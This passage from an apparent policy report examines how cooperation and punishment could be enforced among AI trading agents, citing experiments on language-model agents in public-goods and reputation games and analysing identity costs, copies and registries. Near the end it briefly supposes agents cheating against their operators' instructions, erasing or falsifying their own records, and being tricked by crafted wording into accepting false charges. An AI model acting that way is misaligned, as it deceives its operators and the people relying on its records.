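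The essay also argues that AI agents should help punish, for example by refusing to do business with a company that breaks the law. If agents replace human buyers and never refuse anyone, companies will have less to lose by breaking the law. This argument is good where the classification is reliable, but where it isn't, agents' refusals could ruin an innocent supplier much faster than a few suspicious human buyers would.

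### Do language models pay to punish?

Raphael Köster and colleagues had earlier trained simpler artificial agents, which learned to obey and enforce rules. In a 2022 paper that Hadfield and Koh cite, they report that the agents learned to do both better when the rules included a pointless one.

Recent experiments test agents built on language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment that economists had run with people. In each of fifteen rounds, seven agents each received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the agents. An agent that contributed nothing kept its own tokens and still received a share.

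Before contributing, each agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent either took three tokens from another member or gave that member one. Each agent ended a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 or less |
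|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 | Not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

The first two models in the table hardly punished anyone, but they had no free riders to punish, so we can learn little from that. The last two, which reason at length before answering, are more informative because they produced plenty of free riders. They still rewarded more often than they punished, while people did the reverse.

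The rules also removed a motive that Hadfield and Weingast's theory relies on. The experimenters shuffled the agents' names every round, so nobody could later hold a failure to punish against a particular agent. The models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares agents with people in a similar game. When players could punish, people's contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens, while the agents' fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The comparison is rough, because the agents' punishment rules differed from those in the human experiment.

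### Do records of past conduct help?

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They told each agent to maximise its own points and compared several arrangements that might make cooperation worthwhile. In the table, 0 percent means agents did as badly as if everyone had cheated, and 100 percent means as well as if everyone had cooperated.

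| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| A single game with no help | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a record of each partner's recent actions | 32% |
| The same, with the actions of the partner's earlier partners as well | 23% |
| The same partner every round | 59% |
| A mediator that agents can let play for them | 70% |
| A contract that moves points between players according to what they do | 80% |

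Each of these arrangements can in theory support full cooperation, but records of past conduct did worst in practice. The two kinds of record differed by less than the margin of uncertainty for either, so the extra detail may have made no difference, and it clearly did not help much.

Agents cheated 80 to 100 percent of the time when their partner had cheated in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. In the merchant-judge model, a trader pays his debts because others deal honestly with him if his record is clean. In this experiment, good conduct did not get an agent better treatment than a stranger received.

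Contracts did best, but the experiment itself transferred the points that a contract promised, like a court that never makes mistakes and always collects. The result is therefore better evidence for enforcement than for doing without it.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the more successful models. Cooperation rose to between 90 and 100 percent with repeated partners, mediators and contracts. They could not run it for the records.

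The records listed what agents had done but not whether it was wrong, so an agent that saw a partner cheat could not tell from them whether the partner had been punishing someone. A judge's list of unpaid awards might work better. Tewolde and colleagues suggest testing reputation together with explicit social norms.

Gossip may help for a similar reason. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies agents that choose whether to give something up to benefit another agent and can publish comments about one another. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), such gossip can sustain cooperation when agents read one another's messages before they act. Unlike a bare list of actions, the messages can include opinions about conduct.

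#### Learning a rule from other agents' refusals

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could work out a community's rules from how others treated it. A newcomer and two established agents answered difficult exam questions together. The established agents followed one of 48 arbitrary rules, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". They shared their reasoning only with agents that also followed the rule, and otherwise replied "No response."

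A newcomer that could remember only the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when it ran on a more powerful model, and its accuracy stayed below 30 percent. Newcomers did better with an extra component that rewrote their messages to fit the community's habits, although success varied a lot from rule to rule.

The experimenters then gave the established agents personal habits unrelated to the rule. Newcomers copied these habits as well as the rule. They still did so when answers were limited to 200 words and useless habits, such as writing a sonnet first, took up much of that space. Under these conditions, the model that had followed the rules best lost more than half of both its accuracy and its compliance. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with children, who copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

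A public ruling would spare a newcomer this guesswork. Wynn and colleagues left out explicit rules because they wanted to test more than the ability to follow instructions. They also programmed the refusals, so the experiment does not show whether agents would choose to punish. None of these experiments gave agents a judge's verdict and let them decide whether to act on it at a loss to themselves.

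### What a new name must cost

The merchant-judge model assumes that every trader keeps one identity, but the operator of an AI agent might delete the agent and start another under a new name within seconds. The following calculation, which is original to this report, starts from the 1990 conditions and extends the model to allow for such replacements.

Suppose that a cheat who has lost his case can buy a new identity with a clean record for *F* and trade under it from the next round. Refusing to pay the award now costs him no more than *F*. He therefore pays only if

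f(J) ≤ F

The award must also be large enough to deter cheating and to make an appeal worthwhile, as before, which means that f(J) must be at least max[α−1, f(C)]. An award can meet both requirements only if

F ≥ max[α−1, f(C)]

In the last row of the model's worked example, cheating an honest partner brings an extra 6, and an award just large enough to make the victim appeal also costs the cheat 6. A new identity must therefore cost at least 6, or six times the profit from an honest trade. If it cost only 2, a trader could cheat, refuse to pay the award, buy a new identity and come out 4 ahead, then do the same in the next round. A new identity must cost at least 1 in the first row and 2 in the second. If new identities are free, no award deters cheating, so having a judge doesn't help the traders.

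A simple entry fee would be hard on honest newcomers. In the last row, a trader earns 2/3 a round after paying for his query. With a discount factor of 0.9, all his future earnings are worth 6⅔ when he starts. A fee of 6 would leave him with 2/3, the profit from a single trade.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed a similar problem among internet users in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). When people can change names easily, any newcomer may be a returning cheat, so others have a reason to treat all newcomers badly until they have proved themselves. Friedman and Resnick considered entry fees and identifiers that each person could obtain only once in a given community. The identifiers suit the condition above better, because *F* applies to replacing an identity, so the first one can be free.

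#### Current proposals for agent identity

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a registry that would link each AI agent to a human principal and could suspend or revoke its membership. This could make a new identity harder to get, since a cheat would need another person to stand behind it. The proposal also lists ways the registry could fail, including false links to people and hoarded identities. Someone who collected fifty identities while they were easy to get could cheat fifty times. A trader about to leave the market might also sell his identity for very little, because he would have no more use for it.

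*The Agent Economy* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its agents would have identities independent of any human operator and build reputations on a *blockchain*, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. The ledger can make an old record hard to change, but it does not stop a cheat from opening a new one. Unless something else makes new identities expensive, *F* would be close to zero.

Neither approach has working standards yet. *Governance by Design* (2026) describes existing tools for agent identity as nascent and finds no credential standards in use.

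### When one agent has many copies

A merchant could be in only one port at a time, but an operator can run thousands of copies of an agent. When one copy cheats, the judge has to decide whether to mark that copy's record or the operator's. The operator can simply replace a marked copy, so marking the operator's own record gives the operator more reason to prevent cheating by all the copies.

He could also mark every agent built on the same model. That would resemble the fairs' ban on Milan, which hurt merchants who owed nothing. Many innocent operators would lose business, but the company that made the model would have a strong reason to correct the fault. This makes sense only if the fault lies in the model. If an operator had instructed the agent to cheat, most of the penalty would fall on operators who had no part in it.

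Copies also let an operator cheat many partners at once. Suppose an operator who normally makes one trade at a time starts ten copies under one name, and all of them cheat before the judge has recorded a complaint. On the figures in the last row, the operator gains 70 before paying for queries and risks a future worth only 6. The judge could prevent this by limiting how many deals an identity can have open.

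### Cheap queries and a judge without fees

An AI agent could look up a partner's record for almost nothing. If the query cost in the last row fell from 1/3 to zero, future trade would be worth 9 instead of 6. Any award that cost the cheat between 6 and 9 would then work, and a discount factor of about 0.86 would be enough, instead of 0.9. A new identity would still have to cost at least 6, because the gain from cheating would be the same.

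But if queries were free, the judge would lose the fees that gave him a reason to stay honest. He would need another source of income that depended on his honesty, or someone to supervise him.

Judging a dispute still takes work, even when queries are easy to make. If an agent buys a market report and complains that it is useless, somebody has to read the report and the contract.

### Punishers that make the same mistake

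Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of an agent can make the same mistake at the same time, so their errors do not cancel out. They mention the Flash Crash of 2010, when shares lost about $1 trillion in value in fifteen minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse.

Shared errors could affect a boycott in the same way. In the earlier example, where a boycott needed eight of ten merchants, fewer than two in a thousand innocent traders faced one because each merchant judged independently. If all ten merchants instead rely on copies of one model that always reach the same conclusion, and the model has the same 30 percent chance of accepting a false charge, 300 in a thousand would face a boycott. A dishonest accuser who found a wording that got one copy to accept a false charge could use it on all of them.

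The same copies would be better at acting on a true complaint. If each has a 70 percent chance of believing it, a boycott succeeds 70 percent of the time, compared with about 38 percent for ten independent merchants. Each copy could also predict fairly well what the others would do, which Ada and Bruno had trouble doing. A community of similar agents may therefore coordinate easily but struggle to notice when it is wrong.

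### Agents with nothing to lose

When others boycott an AI agent, its operator loses future business. A well-known company has a lot to lose this way. Someone who sets up an agent for a single fraud places almost no value on future business, so a boycott will not deter that person.

A market could require every agent to leave a deposit that the judge can use to compensate victims. With the figures in the last row, a deposit of 6 would just cover one award. An honest operator would get it back on leaving, so it would be much less of a burden than an entry fee. But the judge would no longer depend on the cheat's willingness to pay, because he could take the money himself, much as the abbot's men at St Ives could take a defendant's horse.

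Penalties also assume that somebody can change the agent's behaviour. Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can be sure what goals an AI agent has acquired in training. It might cheat even if its operator has told it not to and loses money when it does. The operator can then stop using it, but the threat of a boycott would not have prevented the first offence.

### Who controls the record

Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents could erase or falsify their own records. A separate record-keeper would prevent some of that, but would gain the power to exclude agents. A company that ran the main registry could remove a competitor's agents or charge their operators to keep them listed. The merchants at Champagne could do little more than leave when Philip IV turned on them, and leaving would be harder for AI agents if every marketplace relied on the same registry.

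Competing registries would make it easier for both honest operators and cheats to leave any one registry. An agent that owed an unpaid award on one registry could trade on another, just as a debtor at one English fair could trade at the next. Sharing records between registries would close that gap, but an error or a false accusation would then count against an agent on all of them.

Hadfield and Koh also ask whether one breach, perhaps an accidental one, should blacklist an agent permanently. In the merchant-judge model, a trader who pays the damages awarded against him keeps a clean record, which suggests a milder rule. That rule works for a failed delivery, which money can put right, but it would be a poor one for an agent that had leaked a customer's medical files.

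Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to be open about how they work. State law could also help. Unlike the merchants in Champagne, an operator whom a private registry wrongly excluded could, at least in some countries, ask an independent court to correct the record.
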